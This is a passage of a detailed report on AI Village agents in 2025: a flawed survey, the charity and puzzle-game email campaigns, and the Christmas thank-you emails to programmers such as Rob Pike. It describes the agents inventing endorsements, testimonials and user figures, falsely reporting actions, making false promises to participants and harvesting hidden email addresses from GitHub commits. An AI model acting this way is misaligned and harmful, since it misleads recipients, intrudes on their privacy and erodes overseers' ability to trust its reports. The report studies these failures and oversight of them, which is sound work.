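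Such a study works only if participants are randomly assigned to conditions, so that researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the texts rather than the people. Opus 4.1 planned to assign participants by the last digit of their birth year and included a question about it in the survey. But it never built the step that would use the answer to decide which version a person saw. The agents discovered this on 19 September, when they exported the data. They had 39 responses, 31% of their target, but no conditions to compare, so they could not have answered the study's question even with a larger sample.

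#### Finding participants

The agents ran into the usual obstacles when they tried to recruit survey respondents. Reddit blocked them, Discord showed them CAPTCHAs they could not solve, and Hacker News never sent its confirmation email. Miller paid to upgrade the agents' account with the survey service Typeform, whose free plan stopped at ten responses. A human helper agreed to advertise the survey on Discord but managed to post to only one of the eight servers the agents had picked.

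That left email and Twitter. According to AI Digest's summary of the goal, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Harvard, commenting on each professor's research, but this led to almost no responses. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main recruiter. Sonnet ran a large email campaign, in which it made up most of the addresses, and then posted on Twitter. One of its messages was meant for Yoshua Bengio, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Tekofsky did not yet know whether it had reached him.

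If most of the emails failed, the tweet probably brought in most of the 39 participants. For the earlier goals, too, the donors, guests and customers were largely people who followed the Village or saw a public post. Direct approaches to strangers led to a price the agents could not pay, a refusal and a lot of bounced mail. The agents could have achieved nearly everything they did in these months without writing to anyone who had not shown an interest. They were bad at email, though, so this does not prove that email from an AI agent cannot work.

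#### Promises the agents could not keep

The agents' drafts imitated ordinary research paperwork, including its assurances to participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared a screening questionnaire for an experiment with rooms and time slots that did not exist, and promised more than the agents could deliver. GPT-5 made a survey that Tekofsky considered more sensible than Opus 4.1's, but it promised payment when the agents had no money. It also claimed the backing of an ethics review board, a committee that checks before a study begins that participants will be treated acceptably, but no such board had seen the agents' plans.

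GPT-5 never sent its survey to anyone, but the organisers worried that the agents' design would mislead participants about money, confidentiality and ethics approval. They sent three messages to prevent this and suggested that the agents reconsider the study without these elements. Three days into the goal, Miller also told the agents to plan only what they could do with a computer and an internet connection.

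The agents took longer to drop their promise of confidentiality. On 16 September Miller pointed out that they could not offer it, because everything in the Village is public. This was the most serious of the false promises, because answers that have appeared on a public website are hard to take back, while somebody who never receives a promised payment has lost only a few minutes. The agents removed the promise from their materials and added a warning that anyone would be able to see the responses. It is unclear whether anybody had answered the survey before then.

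There is little sign that the agents set out to deceive anyone. Many real consent forms include assurances about pay, privacy and ethical approval, and the agents seem to have copied them without checking whether they were true. So the problem was easy to correct once somebody noticed it, but the organisers could not count on an agent to flag a statement it did not appear to regard as false.

Tekofsky's review of the year lists this intervention first among the cases where oversight proved necessary. It was an early instance of the organisers restricting what the agents could tell outsiders, but it covered only the promises made to participants in one study. It did not limit how many strangers the agents could email, and the organisers had reminded the agents that email was a way to find participants.

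## Checking what the agents write: the emails to charities and journalists in autumn 2025

In the spring of 2025, the agents had sent only eight emails to venues. That autumn, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities, games journalists and others within two weeks. Nobody on the team reviewed the emails before the agents clicked send. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the post that made the campaigns widely known, Tekofsky found that most of them contained false statements.

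### Writing to charities

On 20 October Binksmith told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Under the kickoff message, they were to work on nothing else until the next goal began, unless they eradicated poverty first.

According to AI Digest, the agents spent the first week on spreadsheets and failed uploads. They had collected the rules of benefit programmes in countries such as the United States, India and Brazil for their benefits website, which they called a screener. In the second week Claude Opus 4.1 built its own version, which covered more than 15 programmes in six countries, and put it online on 27 October.

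The next day, with Reddit closed to them, the agents turned to emailing charities and other non-profits, which they sorted into three priority tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the emails to the first tier, which included GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared templates for the second, which included Oxfam. Gemini 2.5 Pro had called for the switch to email, but its screen froze and it spent much of the campaign trying to get back into its mailbox.

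By 29 October the agents had received a refusal from the charity Heifer International, several bounces and a few automatic replies promising an answer within five business days. The goal was due to end that Friday, so the agents did not wait. They sent follow-ups that cited Heifer in support of the tool and set "TODAY ONLY" deadlines, and wrote to at least 20 more organisations.

The deadline mattered only to the agents, since a charity could have used the website just as well a week later. The false urgency resembled the mystery discount that Claude Opus 4 had advertised in July. By the end of 30 October the agents had contacted everyone on their list. AI Digest's summary records no users of the tool.

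### How a refusal became an endorsement

Heifer International gives livestock and training to poor farming families. Tekofsky reports that it turned the agents down twice, with different representatives replying to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich mentions only one reply and thinks it was probably automated. Heifer told Sonnet 4.5 only that it could not accept the request and that the selection procedure was complex.

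Opus 4.1 understood Heifer's reply as a refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined politely but had engaged with the agents, and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents in the group chat that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already use or approve of a product.

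The claim soon reached all the agents through the chat. Only Opus 4.1 had a reply from Heifer to compare it with. According to Kozobarich, the agents then wrote the supposed endorsement into memory as something to include in all future outreach. An agent no longer needed to see the original chat message, because it found the endorsement in its notes at the start of each session.

Tekofsky followed the claim through the agents' emails:

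| Agent | What its emails claimed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested its loading speed; a senior director had tried it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Heifer had adopted the tool and saw potential in it for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally |

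The loading speed had some basis in fact, but o3 had done the test. Other details had no basis at all. Kozobarich quotes an email that said Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut their manual screening time by 90%.

The agents exaggerated their claim about Heifer gradually. In Thing of Things' *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, Tekofsky recalls that they first wrote that Heifer had reviewed the tool. About ten emails later they wrote that Heifer was using it, and after another ten, that Heifer had deployed it worldwide. Tekofsky compares this to a game of telephone that the agents play with themselves. An agent that overstates something slightly in one email can build on the overstatement in the next. The charities could have corrected the agents, but hardly any answered.

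Lost information explains only part of this. Kozobarich's account of memory, in which a summary keeps the conclusion and drops the doubts, fits Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which knew about Heifer only secondhand. But Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof in Opus 4.1's memory, so Opus 4.1 had the refusal in front of it each time it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool. Tekofsky's best explanation is "doublethink", meaning that the agent held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. A larger memory would not have helped, because nothing in the loop made Opus 4.1 check what it wrote against its existing notes before sending it.

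The mistake also appears in accounts of the campaign. AI Digest's summary of the goal, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, says Heifer at least reviewed the screener. Sonnet 4.5 was also the model that originally misread the refusal. In the Thing of Things interview, Tekofsky also paraphrases Heifer's reply as if the charity had reviewed the tool, and guesses that an Opus model misread it. The November post examines the reply and the agents' reasoning directly, so it is the better source on both points. Heifer may not have been able to open the tool, because the website required a password when it went online, though the agents may have shared or removed it.

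### Promoting a puzzle game

On 3 November the organisers gave the agents two weeks to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents decided to copy Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* records that they had their version online by 6 November but then spent a lot of time waiting. On 10 November, after repeated advice to stop waiting and make the game popular, they began a mass email campaign they called a "Chaotic Swarm".

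The agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts, who might have been interested in a new game, but also to schools and the wellness programmes of healthcare organisations. Haiku 4.5 had found that addresses beginning with "wellness@" rarely bounced. The agents drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix" of the kinds of address that worked best, so they were choosing recipients partly by whether an address would accept mail.

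Most of the agents began with accurate emails, but Tekofsky found that they started to invent things after about five to ten messages, this time without a misread letter to build on. Sonnet 4.5 did so at once, telling the games channel Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years", though the model had joined the Village only six weeks before. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers were already using the game as a daily warm-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet included testimonials from people who did not exist and made-up figures for how much people were playing. Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game, which had attracted about 25 visitors by the end of the campaign.

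Haiku 4.5's claim may have come from its own emails. It had written to dozens of healthcare addresses and believed that the messages had arrived. It may then have begun to describe organisations that had received an email as having deployed the game, much as a charity that had answered an email was described as having adopted the screener. This is a guess, because nobody has traced the claims about the game step by step.

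Sonnet 4.5's misreading cannot have been the only cause of the false emails to charities, because the agents also made false claims about the game in the second campaign. Long experience in the Village does not seem necessary for an agent to exaggerate either. According to AI Digest's timeline, Haiku 4.5 joined on 22 October, less than a week before the charity campaign, and it exaggerated as freely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been there since the spring.

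The other companies' models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. o3 sent none. GPT-5 sent seven, in which it repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements, and Tekofsky thinks it would plausibly have gone further if it had sent dozens. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky named it the most honest agent in the Village so far. But most of the Claude agents were also accurate in their first five to ten emails about the game, and Gemini had been locked out of its mailbox for much of the earlier campaign. It may have stopped before the point where the others began to invent things.

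A test outside the Village gives another reason for caution about Gemini's honesty. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents, including one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks made partly impossible, for instance by a broken tool or a missing file. The researchers observed deception in all the agents, which often guessed, simulated a result or quietly used another source, then answered confidently without mentioning the problem. Several models fabricated the missing file. The Village's agents misled outsiders rather than the people who had set the task, but they too filled gaps with something plausible and did not say so.

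### How many emails there were

The organisers later reworded their account of the number. When Willison quoted the November post on 26 December, it read that the agents "sent about 300 emails". It now reads "attempted to send", and adds that only a few dozen reached a human. The published counts measure different things:

| What the count covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to charities by 30 October | 60 to 70 or more | AI Digest |
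| Emails about the game, 10 to 14 November | 120 to 150 | AI Digest |
| Emails attempted by the four Claude agents in both campaigns | about 300 | Tekofsky |
| Emails from those agents that reached a human | a few dozen | Tekofsky |

The two campaign totals add up to about 180 to 220 emails, well short of 300. Both totals come from the site's AI-written summaries, which may omit some emails. Researchers could recount them from the Village's dataset.

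An agent attempts an email when it writes one and tries to send it. If clicking the send button works, Gmail sends the message. The recipient's mail server then accepts or rejects it, and a rejection normally produces a bounce. An accepted message may still end up in a spam folder or a mailbox nobody reads. Agents have also reported sending emails that they never wrote. During the shop contest that summer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported having sent outreach emails and set up promotional pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan emailed to point out that none of this had happened.

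In the game campaign, the agents counted every email that did not bounce as delivered. By that measure, Haiku 4.5 delivered all 60 of its healthcare emails, and Opus 4.1 delivered 23 of the 29 it sent to technology and gaming addresses. Those 83 deliveries, from only part of one campaign, are hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's figure of a few dozen for both campaigns. Both counts could be right if many of the guessed addresses were on servers that accept mail for any name and then discard it if the address doesn't exist.

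The agents also calculated that 29% of the healthcare emails had led to a click, which would be about 17 clicks from 60 emails and far above the usual rate for marketing email. This click rate is poor evidence that the emails found interested readers. By the agents' own figures, email accounted for at most 57% of visitors, or about 14 people out of 25. Some clicks may have been repeat visits, and others may have come from security software, which often opens links in incoming mail to check them.

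The 300 attempts are the better measure of what these agents do when they have email accounts and nobody stops them, while the few dozen deliveries are closer to the number of people they bothered or misled. Most of the emails were not delivered because the agents were bad at finding addresses, a weakness that later models are unlikely to have. An agent that looked up addresses properly could have sent the same false claims to several hundred people.

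### Whether the agents meant to deceive

In November Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had never noticed one state in its reasoning that it would lie and then do so. They found no such statement behind the Claude agents' emails either. The closest was from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning described its invented user numbers as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which gives their purpose but does not acknowledge that they are false.

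The false claims led the organisers to search more widely, and they reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. In a review of the year published in February 2026, Tekofsky reported 64 cases in which an agent had expressed an intention to fabricate information and then done so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. The organisers had not noticed any cases of this kind by November.

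The result is about one case per 1,700 summaries, but this is not the rate at which the agents lied. Much of an agent's reasoning is about where to click next, so there is nothing to lie about. A summary may also omit the one sentence that would reveal a lie, and a model can make something up without writing that it is doing so.

Judging by the emails, this last problem is large. If most of the roughly 300 emails contained false statements, then more than 150 did, which is over twice the number of cases the review found in the reasoning of all the agents. Anyone who relied on the agents' stated intentions to find these emails would have missed most of them.

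Even the 64 cases leave some doubt about intent. An agent that writes that it will make up data may want to mislead somebody, or it may only want a placeholder so it can keep working. Tekofsky found that o3 invented placeholder data more often than the other models and later forgot that the data was fake. In the Thing of Things interview, Tekofsky describes o3 as having fooled itself. The review therefore shows that agents sometimes knowingly make things up, but not that they set out to deceive people.

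Tekofsky also says in that interview that, as far as anyone can tell, the agents who exaggerated about Heifer were not being dishonest, and that they needed feedback to keep them on track. But the published errors all favour the agents, which is a difficulty for this view. If the agents had just been confused, they should sometimes have made Heifer's refusal sound harsher than it was, or told journalists that the game had fewer players than it did. The November post calls the claims "self-serving falsehoods" but leaves readers to decide whether they were lies.

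The agents may have made flattering claims because they were imitating promotional emails. Such emails usually mention satisfied partners and growing numbers of users, and an agent that imitates them will tend to include both, whether or not they exist. The agents' survey materials had included promises of payment and confidentiality in much the same way. If this explanation is right, the agents could have made consistently flattering false claims without planning to deceive anyone.

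Heifer's replies were in the agents' mailboxes, and the visitor numbers were in the website's statistics. A person could have caught the false claims about Heifer and the invented user numbers in a few minutes by comparing the emails with these records, without having to decide what the agents believed or intended.

### What the organisers did

The organisers published *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on 21 November, a week after the game campaign ended. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an observer's account of the Village from that period, the agents' goal since 17 November had been to start a Substack and join the blogosphere.

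The post presents the emails as funny examples and asks the reader to judge whether the agents were lying. It does not discuss whether the agents should have been writing to these people at all, which was Willison's main objection a month later. It also does not mention any correction to the charities that received the false claims or to Heifer, whose name the agents had used to promote their tool. The post originally included a remark that the agents' habit of inventing addresses "protects us", which the organisers have since removed. The remark was fair, because nothing else had stopped most of the emails from reaching people.

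The agents spent several days drafting the survey in September, which gave the organisers time to correct its false promises. But the agents sent each email as soon as they finished it, and later emails could contain false claims that the first few did not.

Tekofsky's review of the year lists the 300 emails among the events that showed a need for new guardrails. The organisers gave the agents no general instruction against unsolicited email until late December, about five weeks after the November post, and Binksmith later conceded that it should probably have come sooner. The organisers have since updated the post to say that they told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, but when it first appeared, the agents were still free to email anyone whose address they could find.

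## Tracing an incident: the Christmas 2025 thank-you emails to well-known programmers

In late December 2025, a month after the organisers had written about the false emails to charities and journalists, the agents were still free to contact anyone. On Monday 22 December, Binksmith gave the ten agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness during Christmas week. By the end of Christmas Day they had recorded 157 acts, many of them thank-you emails to strangers. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious and complained in public. Another programmer then traced the email through the Village's logs, almost minute by minute.

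### A goal with a condition

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the kickoff message, in which Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of humans. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. Binksmith also recommended pursuing many directions in parallel and warning each other if they all started doing the same thing. Binksmith left the choice of method and recipients to the agents.

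The condition could have held the agents back, because needing an answer before they could count an act gave them a reason to choose people who were likely to answer, such as someone who had asked for help. But the same message asked for as many acts as possible in five days, and while the agents could not make strangers reply, they could always send another email.

The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would write to maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Opus 4.5 sent its first email at 19:22 UTC, to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a widely used JavaScript library.

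The agents recorded their acts in tracking spreadsheets and checked each email by a procedure they called "Law M". After clicking send, an agent looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. In the summer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reported sending outreach emails that it never sent, which Law M would have caught. But the procedure confirmed only that a message had left the mailbox. The agents called an act "verified" when Gmail confirmed it, although Binksmith had asked for confirmation from a person.

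Nobody has identified a moment when the agents decided to drop Binksmith's condition, and they may never have noticed dropping it. Willison found a GPT-5.2 email to The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, with "no reply needed" in the subject line. This was considerate, but it discouraged the reply that the act needed to count. The agent had labelled that computer session with the recipient's name and "Law-M".

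According to Tekofsky, the spam happened "without human prompting". No human is known to have suggested thank-you emails, and viewers could no longer write in the chat by then. But the pressure for large numbers came from a human.

### How many emails the agents sent

The day-by-day account on AI Digest's page is one of the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes, and it does not always make clear whose total a figure is:

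| Date | Figure | Whose total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 24 emails | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 22 December | 11 emails | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 23 December | 31 emails | Claude Haiku 4.5, either that day or since the start |
| 23 December | 12 emails | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 23 December | 14 emails, to craft bloggers | One of the two Claude Sonnet agents |
| By 24 December | 118 "verified acts" | Probably all the agents |
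| By 25 December | 157 acts | Probably all the agents |

The last two figures are probably totals for the whole group, although they come straight after sentences about Haiku 4.5. If they were Haiku 4.5's own, it would have done at least 63 acts on Christmas Eve alone, twice its previous highest figure. The emails listed for the first two days add up to between 68 and 92, which leaves a plausible number for the third day if the figures are group totals. A reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a thread copied by the site frontpage, also put the agents' emails at "150ish".

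AI Digest says in its headline for the goal that the agents sent "hundreds" of emails, which is hard to reconcile with 157 acts. The number of emails to strangers may have been even lower than 157, since Gemini's bug fixes would count as acts but not as emails. One agent also said it had thanked all nine of its teammates, and nobody has said whether the total includes those thanks. The headline has changed at least once. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, published on 28 December, quotes a version in which the emails went to "famous programmers". The current version has "developers and educators", which is more accurate, since the agents also wrote to craft bloggers and a teaching charity. The best estimate on record is about 150 emails, which researchers with access to the Village's dataset could check against screenshots of the Sent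 folders.

Very few of these acts met the original condition. By Christmas Day the agents had one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who told them about the chair-caning business. AI Digest also mentions two replies to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 23 December. Isaac Druin gave it detailed feedback, and Binksmith pointed out a limitation involving "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. A localhost link only works on the machine hosting the content, so DeepSeek had probably offered people something they could not open.

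According to Tekofsky, the agents also answered viewers' requests and gave technical support that week. These acts suited Binksmith's condition much better than thank-you notes did, because someone who asks for help will often say whether it worked. But they were slower and depended on people asking for help.

### Whom the agents wrote to

Later in the week, the agents turned to more famous people. On Christmas Eve, Haiku 4.5 wrote to Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, and the investor and essayist Paul Graham. The next day it wrote to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton.

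Opus 4.5 spent Christmas Day thanking pioneers of computing by email. It recorded an email to Anders Hejlsberg, the designer of C#, at 18:14 UTC, one to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:28, and one to Pike at 18:43. A Hacker News reader who opened the agent's public memory that night found a list of 17 names that began with these three, in the same order. The list also included the language designers Bjarne Stroustrup (C++), James Gosling (Java) and Larry Wall (Perl), as well as Brian Kernighan and Ken Thompson, who worked on Unix, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet. The other eight were the computer scientists Tony Hoare, John Hopcroft, Alan Kay, Donald Knuth, Leslie Lamport, Butler Lampson, Barbara Liskov and Robert Tarjan.

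The reader assumed that all 17 people on the list were recipients, which is probably right. Opus 4.5 was sending an email about every fifteen minutes, and at that pace the other fourteen emails would have filled the rest of the four-hour working day. Another reader of the same thread saw Opus 4.5 preparing a message to William Kahan, a numerical analyst who is not on the list. This appears to have been an eighteenth email that the agent was still working on when the day ended.

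The agents do not seem to have kept track of whom the others had already thanked. After writing to Pike, Opus 4.5 considered emailing Eich, Torvalds or Thompson next, although Haiku 4.5 had written to Eich and Torvalds the day before. Neither man is on the list of 17, so Opus 4.5 may have avoided a duplicate, either by luck or because it noticed the earlier emails.

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, reports in *Thanks AI!* that he received a thank-you email signed "Claude Haiku 4.5". He is missing from AI Digest's account. Hickey does not mention the Village, but the email's signature, season and subject all suggest that it came from there.

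In the autumn the agents had made up most of the email addresses they wrote to, but on Christmas Eve, according to AI Digest, Opus 4.5 found a way to look up real ones. Programmers record changes to shared code as "commits", and each commit carries its author's name and email address. GitHub lets users hide their address on their profile, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a commit brings up a plain-text version that includes the author's email address. The method works best on people who have published code, like the programmers Opus 4.5 had chosen to thank. It also bypasses the choice some of them had made to keep their address off their profile.

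### The email to Rob Pike

Besides Go, Pike worked on Plan 9, an experimental operating system from Bell Labs, and on UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. Willison's extract from the logs consists of four status reports that Opus 4.5 wrote while working on what it called "Act #3".

At 18:37 UTC the agent reported that it had found Pike's address through a commit to Go's source code. Its computer session had ended after it typed the address into a new message, so it noted that the email was "NOT sent yet" and started another session. At 18:39 it reported that the address was in place and that it had typed a subject line thanking Pike for "Decades of Unix Innovation", along with Go, Plan 9 and UTF-8, before that session ended too. By 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs using a program that simulates a keyboard, but had not yet taken a screenshot to confirm that they had appeared.

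By its final report at 18:43, Opus 4.5 had clicked send and seen Gmail's notice. The count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, with the new email at the top. It declared the act complete and began looking for the next recipient.

Each of the three unfinished reports listed what remained to be done, so the agent had three chances to reconsider. None of the lists included whether Pike would want a thank-you note from an AI model, or how he might confirm that he appreciated it. The reports do not contain all of the agent's reasoning, so these questions may have come up in the turn-by-turn record. The agent treated the email as a series of fields to fill in, and treated the task as finished once it had sent the message.

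The email was polite and specific. It praised Pike's editors sam and Acme and the books he wrote with Kernighan, and it thanked him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. *It's FOSS* lists nearly the same achievements in its account of Pike's career. A reviewer checking only for false claims, the main problem with the autumn emails, would probably have approved this email. The footer disclosed that the sender was an AI system, but this did not make the message more welcome.

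Pike's copy of the email supports the agent's report. It shows an arrival time of 5:43am, which matches 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's in December. The email, which began "On this Christmas Day", therefore reached Pike on the morning of 26 December. Hawking writes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Pike woke up to it on Christmas Day, but it was still Christmas Day only in other time zones.

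### How Willison found the record

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, had no special access to the Village. Pike's screenshot showed the project's name, so Willison opened its public replay page. He could not easily find the email there, but his browser's developer tools showed that the page was loading large data files that looked like full transcripts.

Willison saved everything the page loaded using his own command-line tool, which opens a page in an invisible browser, waits ten seconds and stores every request and response in one archive. He had asked for village day 265, the first day of the goal, but the email went out on day 268, so the archive evidently covered more than one day. Claude Code, which is built on Claude models, then wrote a script to unpack the archive. A text search turned up Pike's name, and Willison told Claude Code to reconstruct exactly what had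 led another Claude model to send the email. He published the result on 26 December, within about a day of the email.

He had asked it to copy the relevant log entries exactly, so his timeline consists of the agent's own words. The entries are still an agent's reports about itself, but the email Pike received confirms them.

The open logs showed which model had written the message, where it had found the address and what goal it was pursuing, details that the recipient of an unwanted email can seldom find out. They also showed that Hejlsberg and van Rossum had received similar emails that morning. Hacker News readers did their own searches, and one linked to three more examples of the emailing on the replay page. The links' timestamps run from 19:52 to 21:20 UTC, so the campaign continued for at least two and a half hours after the email to Pike.

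The openness also reduced the recipients' privacy. Willison had to black out Pike's email address before publishing the log entries because the agent had written it out in full, and anyone else who downloaded the same files could read it. The Village had taken the address from a commit, where few people would look, and put it in the public record of an experiment that was suddenly attracting a lot of attention.

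### How the recipients responded

Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a message full of swearing. He accused the people behind AI of ruining the planet, spending trillions on unrecyclable equipment and "blowing up society", while taking the time to have their "vile machines" thank him for his work on simpler software. He wrote that he could not remember the last time he was so angry. In a follow-up, he apologised to the world for his "inadvertent, naive if minor role in enabling this assault".

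Hickey replied with a sarcastic letter thanking "'AI' purveyors" for pirating human creative work, destroying education, raising electricity prices and eliminating the entry-level jobs in which programmers learn. Hickey described the agent's email as flattery expressing "an emotion unfelt". Toward the end of the letter, Hickey wrote that he expected agents to flood the remaining channels of human communication, so that people would have to treat any message from someone not in the same room as suspect.

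Both men used the email mainly to condemn the AI industry. A more thoughtful email would hardly have helped, and neither of them asked the Village for anything. Two other programmers wrote to the agents to object to the contact itself. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Dan Abramov, known for his work on React, a tool for building websites, told Opus 4.5 that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". He asked it to tell the entire Village this and to confirm that it had raised the subject for discussion.

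Pike was himself among the first to post machine-written messages to strangers. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to his reaction but points out that in the 1980s he designed Mark V. Shaney, a made-up user of the Usenet discussion network. Bruce Ellis and Don Mitchell wrote the code, which chose each word according to what had followed the preceding words in other people's posts. The program posted in a group for single people, where many readers thought it was a person. Posing as a human made it worse in one respect than what the Village did, although it wrote to a public forum and not to anyone's private mailbox.

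Only one warm reply and four hostile ones are on record, out of perhaps 150 emails, which is too few to show how most recipients felt. Famous programmers with large audiences are also more likely than craft bloggers to complain publicly. According to AI Digest, the agents took most recipients' silence as a good sign, but people who delete an unwanted email are silent too. Blake's reply suggests that a small business may be happier than a celebrity to hear from a stranger, though one reply is weak evidence.

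### Which came first, the complaints or the instruction

According to AI Digest's headline, the agents changed course after receiving the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum. According to the detailed story below it, the agents discovered the complaints at 18:10 UTC on 25 December, and Binksmith told them to stop at 18:00 the next day. On this account, the agents knew about the complaints for nearly a full day before anyone told them to stop, and kept emailing through Christmas Day anyway.

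The first date is almost certainly wrong. By Opus 4.5's own log, it wrote to van Rossum at 18:28 on 25 December, eighteen minutes after it had supposedly read his complaint. Another agent might have written to him earlier, but a second detail is harder to explain away. In the same entry an agent remarks that the two complaints validate "Adam's new policy". Binksmith's reply to Willison, published on 26 December, describes the change to the agents' prompt as one made "for today's run", so the policy did not exist on Christmas Day. If the complaints belong at 18:10 on 26 December, ten minutes after the instruction, everything fits:

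| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December, 18:43 | Claude Opus 4.5 emails Pike |
| 25 December, about 22:45 | Pike takes his screenshot, in which the email is four hours old |
| 26 December, about 06:00 | The first Hacker News thread opens |
| 26 December, 18:00 | The agents' day starts, and Binksmith tells them to stop unsolicited emails |
| 26 December, 18:10 | Claude Opus 4.5 finds the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum |
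| 26 December, 18:37 | Binksmith extends the instruction to GitHub |

The time of the Hacker News thread is estimated from a comment posted about an hour after it opened, which said that the Village would change its task "in 11 hours", apparently counting down to the start of the next working day at 18:00. The thread had 305 points within about two hours. In a later, larger copy of the discussion, a commenter called suralind compared the email to a pay rise of two Polish zlotys, about half a dollar, that a company had given some of its workers, because both gestures of thanks were so small that they felt insulting.

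So the public reaction came first, then the instruction, and Opus 4.5 read the complaints only after that. Binksmith's explanation supports this order, since he cited Pike's "strong negative experience" and a reception from other people that was worse than the organisers had expected.

The agents therefore changed course because the organisers told them to. The complaints may have strengthened their agreement, but the incident doesn't show that the agents would have stopped on their own when a recipient objected. Nobody knows what Opus 4.5 would have done if it had found "Stop" in its mailbox with no new policy in the chat.

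It is not known when Abramov and van Rossum sent their emails. An account in Abramov's name commented on Bluesky's privacy settings in the Hacker News thread in the early hours of 26 December, so he may have written to the agents after reading about Pike. Any reply that arrived after the Village closed at about 22:00 on Christmas Day had to wait some twenty hours for an agent to see it. Binksmith has acknowledged that the agents often leave their mail unread even during working hours. Anyone who replied asking for the emails to stop was writing to a program that was switched off for most of the day. Pike never wrote to the Village, and it was his post that reached the people who could stop the emails.

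## Judging the emails: the objections, the organisers' reply and the rules on contacting strangers

Some people objected to the agents' emails because they were false, others because they were unsolicited or written by a machine. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. The Christmas note to Pike was accurate, but it caused far more anger than the false emails of the autumn.

### Five objections

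| Objection | Emails it fits best | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The email contains false statements | Autumn emails to charities and journalists | Checking each draft against the facts |
| It wastes the recipient's time | All of them | Sending fewer emails, or only useful ones |
| The recipient never agreed to the contact | All of them | Writing only to people who opted in or wrote first |
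| Thanks from a machine are empty or insulting | Christmas emails | Not having agents send thanks |
| No person decided to write | All of them | Having a person choose each recipient |

Willison cared most about the last of these. He quoted the organisers' November post about the false emails and wrote that it "completely misses the point". He thought that agents would obviously make mistakes, and that the organisers were wrong to let them email strangers without human review. Taking up a stranger's time, he wrote, "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

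Willison was right about the November post, which ranks the agents by how truthful their emails were. By his standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accurate emails were as objectionable as the rest, because no person had decided to send them either.

It is less clear that this objection matters most. In the Hacker News thread copied by frontpage, a commenter called minimaxir pointed out that startups were sending unsolicited email like this in the 2010s, before they had language models to write it. People decided on those campaigns, and the recipients still got spam. But someone who has to think about each recipient will send fewer messages than ten agents can, and will find it harder to disown them. So Willison's rule would mostly help by reducing the number of emails, and would do less for the people who still received one.

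The rule would also do little about empty thanks. Another commenter, Valodim, argued that an AI cannot meaningfully thank a human, and that human review doesn't change this. Willison thought much the same about AI thank-you notes, and compared the reaction with the backlash against a Google advertisement in which Gemini helps a child write to their hero. But the child in the advertisement did want to write, so anyone who disliked it was objecting to something other than the lack of a human decision to write.

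Commenters also disagreed about who had sent the emails. In frontpage's copy of the thread, crawshaw insisted that three people at Sage, not an AI, had emailed Pike using a tool, because a human has to accept an email provider's terms and pay the bill. Someone else asked whether Apple would then be responsible for everything people do with an iPhone. The comparison is poor because Apple doesn't tell its customers what to do with their phones, while the organisers owned the agents' accounts, wrote the goal and ran the software.

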